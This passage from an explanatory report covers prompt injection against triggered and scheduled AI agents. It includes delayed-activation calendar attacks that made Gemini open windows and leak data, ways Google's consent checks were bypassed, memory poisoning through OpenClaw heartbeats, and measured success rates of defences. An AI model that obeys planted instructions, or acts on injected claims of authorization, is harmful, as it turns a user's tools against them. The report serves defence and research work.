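At a rate of one attack per 3.3 million items, a typical repository with a few hundred issues has probably never received a hidden attack. The number of attacks also showed no clear upward trend over the four months with complete data.

But the average rate is a poor guide to the risk for projects that attackers choose deliberately. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow first. Google's Gemini CLI project received four attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of the four was number 28,901. The project therefore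 received at least one attack per about 7,200 items, more than 400 times the overall rate.

The overall rate is also a lower bound. It leaves out hostile text in plain view, text in code and configuration files, and any attack the models failed to flag. But some of the 43 look like security research, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works.

When Nakibly and Babo checked again on November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Any agent that later reads one of those issues for background will also receive the hidden text.

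Nakibly and Babo separately tested how often the attacks succeed by giving all 43 to five recent models, with simulated tools and one response per attack. Four of the models never complied. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied with eight (19%), including half of the attempts to forge a verdict. With HTML comments removed, it complied with none. Developers tend to choose small models for agents that run on every new issue, so the models most vulnerable to these attacks may well be the most exposed to them.

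Resistance also had a drawback, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, compared with six when the researchers removed the hidden text. In such a case, the attacker gains no secrets but does stop the agent from handling the issue.

### Text that waits for the user's reply

In the attacks described so far, the hostile text takes effect in the run where the model first reads it. It can also have no effect until the user acts. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, using their own accounts on the web and mobile versions of Google's Gemini assistant and on the Gemini-powered Google Assistant.

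The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add the event before the victim has responded. When the victim later asks Gemini about the week's meetings, the title enters the model's context with the rest of the calendar. The instructions are to wait until the victim gives an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", and then perform a certain action. Gemini lists the meetings, and when the victim says thanks, it opens the windows of the victim's apartment.

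Delaying the instruction gets around a safeguard. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, an earlier post about the same weakness, explains that Gemini wouldn't use its tool for private documents and email in a turn when it had read untrusted content. The block ended with that turn, but the untrusted content stayed in the conversation, so an instruction that took effect after the user's next message avoided the block. In the calendar attacks, the part of Gemini that reads the calendar couldn't start the part that controls the home, but its output went to a central model that could.

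*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes delayed activation as a way to defeat designs that stop an agent from changing its plan after it reads untrusted content. When the user replies, the agent makes a new plan with the untrusted content still in its context.

Waiting has other advantages for the attacker. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) compares two attacks in which one app connected to ChatGPT plants instructions about another. The instructions make the model either use the second app immediately or wait until the user asks for it. Waiting is more reliable because the model is already about to call a tool and doesn't have to start an unrequested action. The user is also less likely to notice, because they just asked for that app.

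Delay also makes the attack harder to detect. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,896 simulated cases. In most of them, the attack plants hostile text during one request, and a later, harmless request sets it off. The later request may bring in nothing suspicious, so a filter that checks only newly arrived content can miss the attack. Against Gemini 3 Flash, each of the three types of attack in the study had an average success rate above 50%. The results from GitHub call for some caution about simulated cases, but Li and colleagues also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a real coding agent.

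### How serious the calendar attacks were

Nassi and colleagues list 14 kinds of harm. Besides opening windows, they turned on a boiler and lights, deleted calendar events, and sent the subject of a private email to an outside website. On Android phones, the assistant could also open other apps. In one demonstration, thanking the assistant made the user's phone join a Zoom meeting and stream live video of the user.

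The researchers rated each harm with a method adapted from a car security standard. They scored an attack's likelihood from 0 to 3 on each of six factors and averaged the scores. Most of the attacks need only standard equipment (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular time (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a common action by the victim (2). These scores average 2.5, and 2.4 or above counts as "very likely". The researchers then combined likelihood with the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although the ratings in their text put ten of the 14 (71%) in that range.

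The label "very likely" is misleading, because the six factors measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. The GitHub study does count attempts, but we can't tell from it how many people could have made one.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk with a full set of defences. An attacker would then need expert skills, special hardware and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, and no threat rates above medium. But the score is only just below 1.2, where "moderately likely" begins, so one more point on any factor would return the most harmful attacks to high risk.

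### After Google's fixes

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring the user's confirmation for more of the sensitive actions, improving its filter for suspicious links, and adding classifiers to detect hostile instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations to check that the defences worked. Google fixed the problems before publication, but its statement called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

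SafeBreach, the security company where one of the three researchers works, then looked for a way around the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes delivering the hostile text through message notifications, which Gemini can read aloud. Gemini now refused every instruction to wait for "yes" or "thanks" and then act, though such instructions had worked before. But if Gemini asked whether to open the window and the user said yes, it opened the window. SafeBreach inferred that the new check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to see whether the reply made sense as permission.

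The researcher therefore made Gemini output a request for permission that the user wouldn't notice, along with a harmless question that the user would answer. The user's "yes" to the harmless question counted as consent to open the window. SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that an improved classifier now blocked it. The attack needed none of the special hardware assumed in the 2025 risk estimate, though Google's defences were not exactly the same as those in the estimate.

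Another calendar attack became public in January 2026. The security company Miggo put instructions in an invitation's description, and Gemini followed them when the user asked a routine question about their schedule. According to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026), Gemini created a new event containing a summary of the user's private meetings, and in many companies the attacker could then read that event. Google uses a separate model to detect hostile prompts, but these instructions looked innocuous. Google had fixed the problem by the time SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported it.

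### What a user's message authorises

In all of these attacks on Gemini, the last input before the harmful action was a genuine, recent message from the account's owner. An activation gate that accepts only the owner's messages would have allowed all of the attacks. Such a gate can confirm that the user wrote something, but the user may not have asked for what the agent does next, as when someone just says "thanks" after hearing about their meetings.

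A harness could instead check whether the message calls for the action. This would stop the original window attack, since "thanks" doesn't refer to windows. The check has to be fairly precise, though. In Miggo's attack the user asked about the calendar, and the harmful action also took place there, but the question authorised Gemini only to read the user's events, not to create one.

Short replies are harder to handle because the meaning of "yes" depends on the question. If hostile text can influence the model's output, the attacker can write the question too, and the conversation will then appear to contain consent. A "yes" can be relied on only if the harness can establish which question the user saw or heard. One way to ensure this is to have ordinary code present a question that names the exact action and contains no text from the model.

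## Agents that wake on a timer and remember earlier runs

The calendar attacks on Gemini took effect only when the victim said something, even if it was just "thanks". With an agent on a timer, the activation gate checks the clock and the harness sends a prompt saved earlier, so the run starts even if the owner is away and says nothing. If the agent also has a memory, text it reads during one run can affect the advice it gives its owner days later.

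### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal agents that keep notes between conversations and exchange messages with their owners through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to its documentation, OpenClaw's heartbeat originally ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. At each heartbeat, the harness sent the model a stored prompt, word for word, as the user message. The prompt contained instructions to read a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The checklist had entries such as a quick scan of the owner's inboxes for anything urgent. The model then worked through its usual loop with its usual tools. If its reply started or ended with HEARTBEAT_OK and contained at most 300 other characters, the harness dropped the reply.

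The silent reply spares the owner up to 48 messages a day. The chat window also hides the heartbeat prompts, so most runs leave nothing visible there. A record can remain in the stored transcript, but few owners are likely to read it.

The gate skips the run outside any active hours the owner has set, or if the checklist file exists but is effectively empty. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model works out what to do.

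By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main *session*, the stored conversation that the harness resends with each call to the model. The model can therefore use what the owner said earlier, and anything it reads during the heartbeat can stay in the conversation. Resending this long history is expensive. OpenClaw estimates that a run uses about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens instead of at most 240,000.

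Sending the prompt as a user message blurs the distinction between a saved prompt and live input, which Anthropic's scheduled tasks are designed to keep. OpenClaw's harness flags heartbeat runs internally, so its own code can still distinguish the two. But a check that only looks for a recent user message would find one every half hour, even if the owner were away.

OpenClaw has since redesigned the feature twice. The first redesign, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, replaced the file with private notes attached to the timer. The second replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. The default behavior is still much the same, though. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation.

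### Scheduled tasks in commercial assistants

Commercial assistants also have timers, generally with tighter limits on how often they can fire. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved prompts that Claude Code runs in the cloud. The shortest interval is one hour, each account has a daily cap on recurring runs, and every run gets a new session. The agent needs no approval during a run, and it can run shell commands and use any connected service that the routine includes. A new routine includes all of the user's connected services by default, and anything the agent posts through them appears under the user's name.

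ChatGPT's tasks run at most once an hour and pause automatically if the user is inactive, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists limits on active tasks, from three on the free plan to 15 on the Pro and Enterprise plans, and mentions a task may be waiting for approval. Free users can schedule a recurring task no more than once a day.

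A minimum interval between runs does little to limit the total number of runs unless the number of tasks is also limited. Fifteen hourly tasks could start 360 runs a day if the plan's usage limits allowed it, over seven times as many as OpenClaw's default check.

### Agents that set their own triggers

In OpenClaw's original design, the checklist is an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, and the owner can ask the agent to edit it. The documentation also suggests adding a line to the stored prompt that tells the agent to rewrite the checklist whenever it becomes stale.

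Suppose an agent with this permission reads an email containing a hidden instruction to add an item to the checklist. If the model complies once, every later heartbeat includes the attacker's item in the list that the model is told to follow strictly. The attacker doesn't have to send anything else, and the item can affect 48 runs a day until someone reads the file.

Editing the checklist changes what the runs do but not how often they happen. An agent that can create scheduled jobs can change both, and even an early version of OpenClaw's scheduler included a tool for creating them. The number of activations in the activity formula then depends partly on the model's output. The activation gate can't correct this by checking the clock, because a job that began with a stranger's email comes due the same way as one the owner wanted.

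An attacker could also use the checklist to stop runs. OpenClaw skips the heartbeat when the checklist file is effectively empty, so deleting the entries would turn off the checks without changing the timer. This might be more useful than an extra run to someone who wanted an agent to miss a fraud warning.

Most self-scheduling is presumably harmless and convenient. OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes an agent that notices when its user has asked for much the same job several times and offers to schedule it. The agent restates the task and the times in plain words. If the user confirms, it creates the job, runs it once as a visible test, and removes it if the test fails. Because the user has already seen what the job produces, their consent is better informed than if they had only read a description of a new job.

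OpenClaw tells users that their confirmation "gates creation", but the confirmation step is only guidance in the model's prompt. If the model skipped the question, only the separate tool policy and approval settings could stop it from creating the job. The job is also active from the start. OpenClaw says this is because its scheduler reports failures in active jobs, whereas a disabled job waiting for confirmation could be forgotten.

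### Keeping control of the schedule

The simplest remedy is to prevent the agent from changing its own schedule. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* says that agents in a sandbox don't get the scheduling tool by default. The owner can also let an agent propose its next check within fixed limits. If the limits are 15 minutes and four hours, the harness moves any proposal outside that range to the nearest limit. The agent can then run between about six and 96 times a day, and the text of an email can't make it run more often.

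According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, a job that an agent creates can use only the tools available at the time, and the agent can't add more later. An agent without shell access therefore can't get it by scheduling a job. The agent can still repeat anything it could already do. It can also rewrite the notes for its own scheduled job, so the checklist problem remains, but it doesn't gain access to other jobs' notes this way.

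Another remedy is to require approval for each new trigger. OpenClaw can do this for *streams*, which keep a command running and wake the agent when the command prints certain lines, such as errors in a log. If the owner has set command approval to "always", OpenClaw shows the command and requests approval to start it. The request includes a notice that the stream will continue after the conversation ends and restart by itself after interruptions. If the owner refuses, OpenClaw saves nothing.

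Approving a trigger deserves more care than approving a single action because one approval can cover many runs. A job that runs every 30 minutes starts 17,520 times a year. What the owner approved can also change later. Changing a stream's command or the lines it matches requires a new approval, but unrelated edits to the message it sends the agent do not. Approval doesn't permanently freeze the contents of a script the command runs, either. GitHub has a similar problem when someone edits an issue after a maintainer has read it.

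Expiry dates, like the one GitHub offers for workflows, also limit the harm from triggers that the owner should not have approved. A job that runs every 30 minutes and expires after a week can run at most 336 times. OpenClaw normally deletes one-off jobs after they succeed, and Claude Code disables one-off routines after they run. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can end a recurring job after a set number of runs, according to the company's *Cron Internals*. ChatGPT's pause for inactive users is arguably better than a fixed date because it stops the runs when nobody is likely to be reading the results. But an expiry date offers little protection if the agent can create a replacement job.

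Active hours help for a similar reason. Running a half-hourly check only between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. cuts it from 48 runs a day to 28, with none while most owners are asleep. OpenClaw can also run a short script first and call the model only if something has changed, which reduces the cost and how often the model reads outside text.

### From a social network to long-term memory

Strangers may control what an agent reads when it wakes, even if its owner controls every timer. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) traces false information through OpenClaw in three stages. In the *exposure* stage, the agent reads a false claim during a heartbeat. In the *memory* stage, the claim stays in the session and may later enter MEMORY.md, a file of long-term notes that the harness loads into new sessions. In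 the *behaviour* stage, the agent relies on the claim when it helps its owner.

For example, an email that appears to come from a colleague might recommend a particular version of a program. The agent reads the email in the background, without the owner ever reading it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to deploy the program, and the agent chooses that version.

To test this without exposing real agents to false claims, the researchers built MissClaw, an isolated replica of Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network used mainly by AI agents. They set up five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, from bold to sceptical, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They then planted false claims in three domains, with three cases in each:

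- **Software security:** posts recommended versions of real software packages that had known security flaws.
- **Finance:** posts recommended one of two fictional cryptocurrency services and left out a serious weakness in its design.
- **Academic references:** posts discussed papers that don't exist.

A post counted as misleading an agent if the agent cited the invented paper or recommended the flawed option without mentioning the risk. A language model made these judgements, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

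In the first experiment, the agents received a related question immediately after the heartbeat, in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the post misled the bold agent in 61% of tests, the highest rate among the five agents. The average was 47%, and the rate for the sceptical agent was 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than whether a moderator had written the post. This favours attackers, who can easily open several accounts but will rarely be moderators.

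Giving the agents web search lowered the average only to 44%. The agents could choose whether to search, and they sometimes trusted the post even after searching.

The second experiment tested whether the claims would persist into a new session. After the heartbeat, the agents did ordinary tasks, and the user then asked them, more or less explicitly, to save what they had learned. The researchers then asked their question in a new session. In the third experiment, they repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones in a growing feed. The table shows the results without web search.

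| What the user asked the agent to save | One post: saved | One post: misled later | Mixed feed: saved | Mixed feed: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting (a casual hint) | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Useful findings from the whole session, in MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

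The two highest figures, 91% for saving the claim and 76% for misleading the agent in a later session, come from the conditions most favourable to the attacker. The heartbeat directed the agent to the false post, and the user then explicitly asked for a review of the session. With web search, the 76% rate fell to 42%. In the mixed feed, which is closer to ordinary use, the highest rate of later influence was 18%, or 11% with search. That is still high for an attack that needs only a few accounts and could reach every agent that reads the feed.

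When the user didn't ask the agent to save anything, no false claim reached long-term memory and no agent gave the wrong advice later. This suggests that the errors in the other rows came from the saved notes, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. A false claim might still enter the notes without a request, because OpenClaw, depending on its settings, can use a model to choose what to save before it shortens a long conversation.

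Zhang and colleagues used the version of OpenClaw from January 24, 2026. A fix proposed on February 16, and introduced in a later version, removes heartbeats that end in HEARTBEAT_OK from the session's transcript. This should help when the agent reads a false post and reports nothing, but it doesn't cover heartbeats that produce an alert. The researchers argue that the underlying risk remains as long as background runs share the owner's session. They didn't repeat the experiments on the newer version. They also tested only one family of models, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

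### Why the attack needed no commands

The planted posts were ordinary recommendations, and the comments agreed with them. They contained no instructions to ignore the owner or use a tool, so a filter that looks for hostile commands would not detect them. The agent did roughly what its owner wanted at each stage: it read the feed, saved what seemed useful and consulted its notes.

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still be vulnerable, because a false claim can mislead it even when treated only as data. The agent needs some way to judge whether a claim is true, or at least to remember who made it.

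Saving a claim to memory can remove information about its source. A post in the feed has an author and comments, but a note in MEMORY.md may record only that a certain version is stable. Zhang and colleagues call this *source laundering*. When an owner asks an agent to look something up, the answer often includes a link the owner can check. Advice from memory looks like the agent's own knowledge, and the owner may trust it more. The researchers compare this to the *sleeper effect* in psychology, in which a claim continues to influence people after they forget that its source was unreliable.

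They suggest recording the source of each memory, making heartbeats more visible, running them in separate sessions, and checking memories from background runs more strictly before using them in sensitive tasks. They didn't test any of these measures.

### Labels that record where text came from

A *provenance label* records where text came from and can also mark whether the harness should treat it as trusted. The label is useful only if it stays with the text as it passes between parts of the software. An OpenClaw security advisory from April 2026, listed as GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026), describes a case where the label did not stay with the text.

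OpenClaw could start an isolated run to handle a webhook from an outside service. It then added the run's output to the main session's event queue to keep the main agent informed. OpenClaw should have marked the output as untrusted but didn't, so the output appeared in the main session as a trusted "System:" event. If an attacker's text had influenced the isolated run, the main agent could receive the result as though it came from OpenClaw itself.

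The flaw didn't directly bypass login checks, tool restrictions or the sandbox. The advisory rates its severity as low, although GitLab also lists a medium score of 5.3 out of 10. The low rating seems reasonable because an attacker would still have to get the main agent to do something harmful. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw by keeping the untrusted label and passing it along during delivery, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026).

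Three other OpenClaw advisories that month describe similar mistakes. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) concerns output from background programs, and GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) concerns outside input that OpenClaw had not cleaned. In GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), OpenClaw put messages from authenticated senders into the trusted channel, although authenticating a sender does not make the message's content trustworthy.

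In the webhook case, text with no label counted as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then make the agent too cautious instead of too trusting. The role-confusion experiments suggest that even correct labels have limited influence on a model. Labels give more protection when ordinary code acts on them, for instance by refusing to save untrusted text to long-term memory.

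### Separate sessions for background runs

If heartbeats pollute the conversation because they share its session, the obvious remedy is to give them their own. OpenClaw offers four arrangements for scheduled jobs:

| Session | What the run can draw on | What the owner's conversation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Main | The existing conversation | The run, which can include what the agent read |
| Current | A recent part of the conversation | The final result |
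| Isolated | No earlier conversation | The final result, if OpenClaw delivers it there |
| Custom | The history of a separate named session | The final result, if OpenClaw delivers it there |

An isolated session should block most of the short-term influence in the first experiment, since the false post would never enter the conversation where the owner asks for advice. The session's final result can still bring a false claim into that conversation, but it is much shorter than a whole feed and the owner can read it. A custom session protects the owner's conversation in the same way, but a false claim can stay in the session's history and affect later runs of the job.

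Isolating a background run doesn't protect long-term memory if the run can write to MEMORY.md. A false claim can pass from the isolated session into the file, and from there into every new conversation. The harness would also have to block those writes or hold them until the owner has reviewed them.

Isolated runs are less useful for jobs that depend on an earlier conversation. If an owner mentions that they need a plumber's quote before Friday, a heartbeat in the main session can alert them when the quote arrives by email. An isolated run has no record of the conversation, so it treats the quote like any other unread email. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* recommends a heartbeat if the prompt needs the conversation's context, and a scheduled job with a fresh session if it doesn't.

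Many jobs, such as a morning news summary or a check that a server is running, don't need the context and work just as well in a fresh session. Isolating these jobs is one of the few security measures that save money, which is the main reason OpenClaw's heartbeat documentation recommends it. However, isolation was off by default in both versions of the heartbeat.

The "current" arrangement is a reasonable compromise for jobs like watching for the plumber's quote. The run can use recent conversation, and the emails it reads stay out of the owner's session unless the final result repeats them. But the run has private conversation and strangers' text in the same context, so a hostile email could contain instructions telling the agent to send the conversation to someone else. An agent with this arrangement should therefore be unable to message anyone but its owner.

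## Keeping trigger content from directing the agent

Preventing an agent from messaging strangers limits the harm a hostile email can cause, but the agent still reads the email. Many agents started by events have to, because their job is to handle what strangers write. Filtering by author would hide the text they need, and cleaning the text leaves plain-English instructions intact. Other defences let the agent use a payload but limit how far the payload can determine the agent's actions.

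Suppose an online shop has an agent that wakes whenever someone submits a support ticket. Its standing instruction is to pick one of eight labels, such as "billing" or "delivery", and draft a reply for an employee to check and send. It can look up orders, and it also has an email tool it doesn't need for this job. An attacker submits a ticket that asks about a late parcel but also tells the agent to email them another customer's address. In the simplest design, the harness puts the ticket into the prompt and relies on the model to ignore that instruction.

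### Marking text and ranking instructions

Developers can make it clearer to the model that the ticket is untrusted text. *Spotlighting* marks or encodes untrusted text to set it apart from the surrounding instructions. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the real task after the untrusted text. Developers can also train a model on an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by source and places the developer's above anything in a ticket.

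These methods do well against attacks that researchers wrote in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching on the AgentDojo benchmark. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% rate for their model, which was specially trained to resist injection.

Nasr and colleagues then used *adaptive* attacks, which revise the hostile text according to how the defended system responds. They tested 12 defences, most of them designed to stop prompt injection. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

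| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
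| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In a contest with over 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

These rates measure how often an attacker with ample computing power, many attempts and useful feedback, such as a detector's confidence score, eventually finds text that works. A rate of 95% therefore doesn't mean that a single hostile ticket has a 95% chance of working. The shop's attacker gets less feedback, because they see only the replies an employee sends, though they could practise elsewhere on the same model. The models in the study are also old now, and newer results are scarce for some kinds of agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes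 adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as still limited in scope.

Training a model to resist injections can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant tasks that only involved reading, such as summarising the inbox. Some emails claimed that the user had already authorized the assistant to reply. An ordinary Llama model wrongly replied to 54% of these emails, and the version trained with SecAlign replied to 88%. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist typical injection wording without improving its judgement of what the user had authorized.

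Marking the ticket is still worthwhile because it is easy and stops crude attacks. But if the agent can email customers' addresses to strangers, the shop needs a defence that works even when the model follows the hostile text.

### Fixed actions and fixed plans

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply this principle, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

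The strictest is the *action selector*, in which the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions and never receives their results. The support agent might choose one of the eight labels and one of five reply templates, and ordinary code would then apply both. The hostile ticket can't make the agent email an address, because that action isn't on the list. The ticket can lead to at most 40 outcomes, and a developer can check in advance that all are tolerable.

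A wrong label is one of those outcomes. The ticket's writer could get it marked "urgent" to jump the queue, or "spam" to suggest that the shop ignores complaints. The harm is limited to that ticket if code supplies the ticket number. Google's example workflow did not ensure this. The list should also leave out any label that starts other software, such as the "ready for agent" label that some GitHub projects use, because a wrong label could then start a run.

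Five templates won't cover every question, so the shop may want the agent to write its own replies. With *plan-then-execute*, the model lists its steps before it reads any untrusted content, and the harness allows only those steps. The support agent would use the standing instruction to plan four steps: read the ticket, look up the order, set a label and save a draft. The hostile ticket can't add a step that sends an email.

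Trigger content can still change what goes into the planned steps. The ticket might lead the model to look up someone else's order and put that person's address in the draft, all without the agent leaving its plan. The employee who checks the draft might notice the address, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection can also hide data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

### A model in quarantine

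The developer Simon Willison proposed the *dual LLM* design in 2023. A *privileged* model plans the work and can use tools but never receives the ticket. A *quarantined* model reads the ticket but has no tools and can only return values to the rest of the system.

The harness can require each value to have a fixed type. The label must be one of the eight, the order number must have ten digits, and the answer to "Is the customer asking for a refund?" must be yes or no. Code rejects anything else, so an instruction to send an email can't pass from one model to the other. These checks can't make a draft reply safe, because it is free text. The privileged model therefore refers to the draft only by a name, such as $DRAFT, and ordinary software inserts the text when it saves the draft.

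The quarantined model may return a value that has the right type but is wrong, such as an incorrect label or a real ten-digit order number that belongs to someone else. Code should also check that the order belongs to the account that sent the ticket. The draft can still contain anything the hostile ticket specifies, including a link to a fake payment page.

*Context minimization*, another of the six designs, can protect the draft. Once the harness has the label and the order number, it discards the ticket and makes a new call to a model, which writes the reply from those values and the order record. This model never receives the hostile wording, but it also doesn't receive useful details, such as a customer's remark that the courier left the last parcel in the rain, unless the developer has created a field for them.

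If a timer wakes the agent to handle a batch of tickets, the harness can make a separate quarantined call for each one, so a hostile ticket can't affect the other tickets' labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this *map-reduce*.

Even a label can leak data. A choice among eight labels carries three bits of information, and a 16-digit card number contains about 53. If the labelling model could read the card number and the attacker could see the labels, the labels on 18 tickets would be enough to reveal it. Giving that model only the ticket prevents this.

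### CaMeL and the origin of data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines the dual LLM design with *information-flow control*, a method from conventional computer security that labels data by origin and restricts where it can go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, which calls tools and the quarantined model. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

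Suppose the hostile ticket gets the agent to look up another customer's order. The order record carries a tag that names that customer as the only outsider who may read it, and the agent's draft reply inherits the tag. When the program tries to save the draft as a reply to the ticket's writer, the policy blocks the call because the writer isn't a permitted reader. A wrong label or a false statement in the draft would still get through, because neither reveals anyone's data. A policy could refuse all labels that come from an untrusted ticket, but then the agent couldn't do its job.

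Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks per model in each arrangement:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
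| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers turned off the policies on data, so these results come only from fixing the program in advance.

All the attacks that got past CaMeL used the same weakness, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *boundary laundering*. If the shop had one agent to read tickets and another to write replies, the first might send the second a message such as "Reply to this ticket", followed by the ticket's text. The second agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so any hostile text in the ticket reaches the model that writes the agent's program. The researchers' new version, *multi-CaMeL*, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

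The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because these attacks were not adaptive and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, caution against directly comparing results for defences that work at different layers, so CaMeL's 0.2% should not be compared directly with the 95% for spotlighting. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it. The model that writes the program never receives the ticket, so rewording the ticket doesn't help an attacker.

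This security makes the agent less useful. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the program's steps were fixed before any data arrived. For example, a program written for one order could not look up a second if the ticket turned out to concern two, as an ordinary agent could.

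CaMeL's tags also have a gap, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) illustrates with small programs. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a private record meets some condition. If the condition is false, the variable stays "no" and the interpreter adds no tag, even though the "no" reveals that the record doesn't meet the condition. One such bit matters little, but an attacker who can submit many tickets could collect more.

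### Newer versions of CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a program may do a lot of expensive work before its last step fails. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of it, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a standard verification tool examines every path through them. The rules can cover an entire run, for example:

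always (ticket open → eventually ticket closed)

CaMeL can't naturally express this rule because no single tool call breaks it. If a program fails the check, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model a description of the path that broke the rule, and the model tries to repair the program. The analysis assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features of Python such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove much about a program in advance. CaMeLoT can check programs in advance partly because CaMeL's interpreter accepts only a limited part of Python.

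Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because a program has to allow for many more situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per program, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack that leaves the program unchanged. The program specifies a click on a post's upvote button, and a separate model finds the button on the screen. The attacker puts text on the page to misdirect that model to the downvote button of a different post. If the support agent worked through a help-desk website, a similar attack might turn a click on "Save draft" into a click on "Send". It would be safer to connect the agent directly to the help desk's software and give it no function for sending.

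### When there is no user request

Designs that plan in advance base the plan on a trusted user's request. When a ticket triggers the support agent, no user has asked for anything, and the only trusted text is a standing instruction that someone may have written months earlier. If a developer puts the ticket where the user's request normally goes, the planning model will read any hostile text in it, and the design will offer almost no protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that plan-then-execute doesn't stop injections in the user's prompt.

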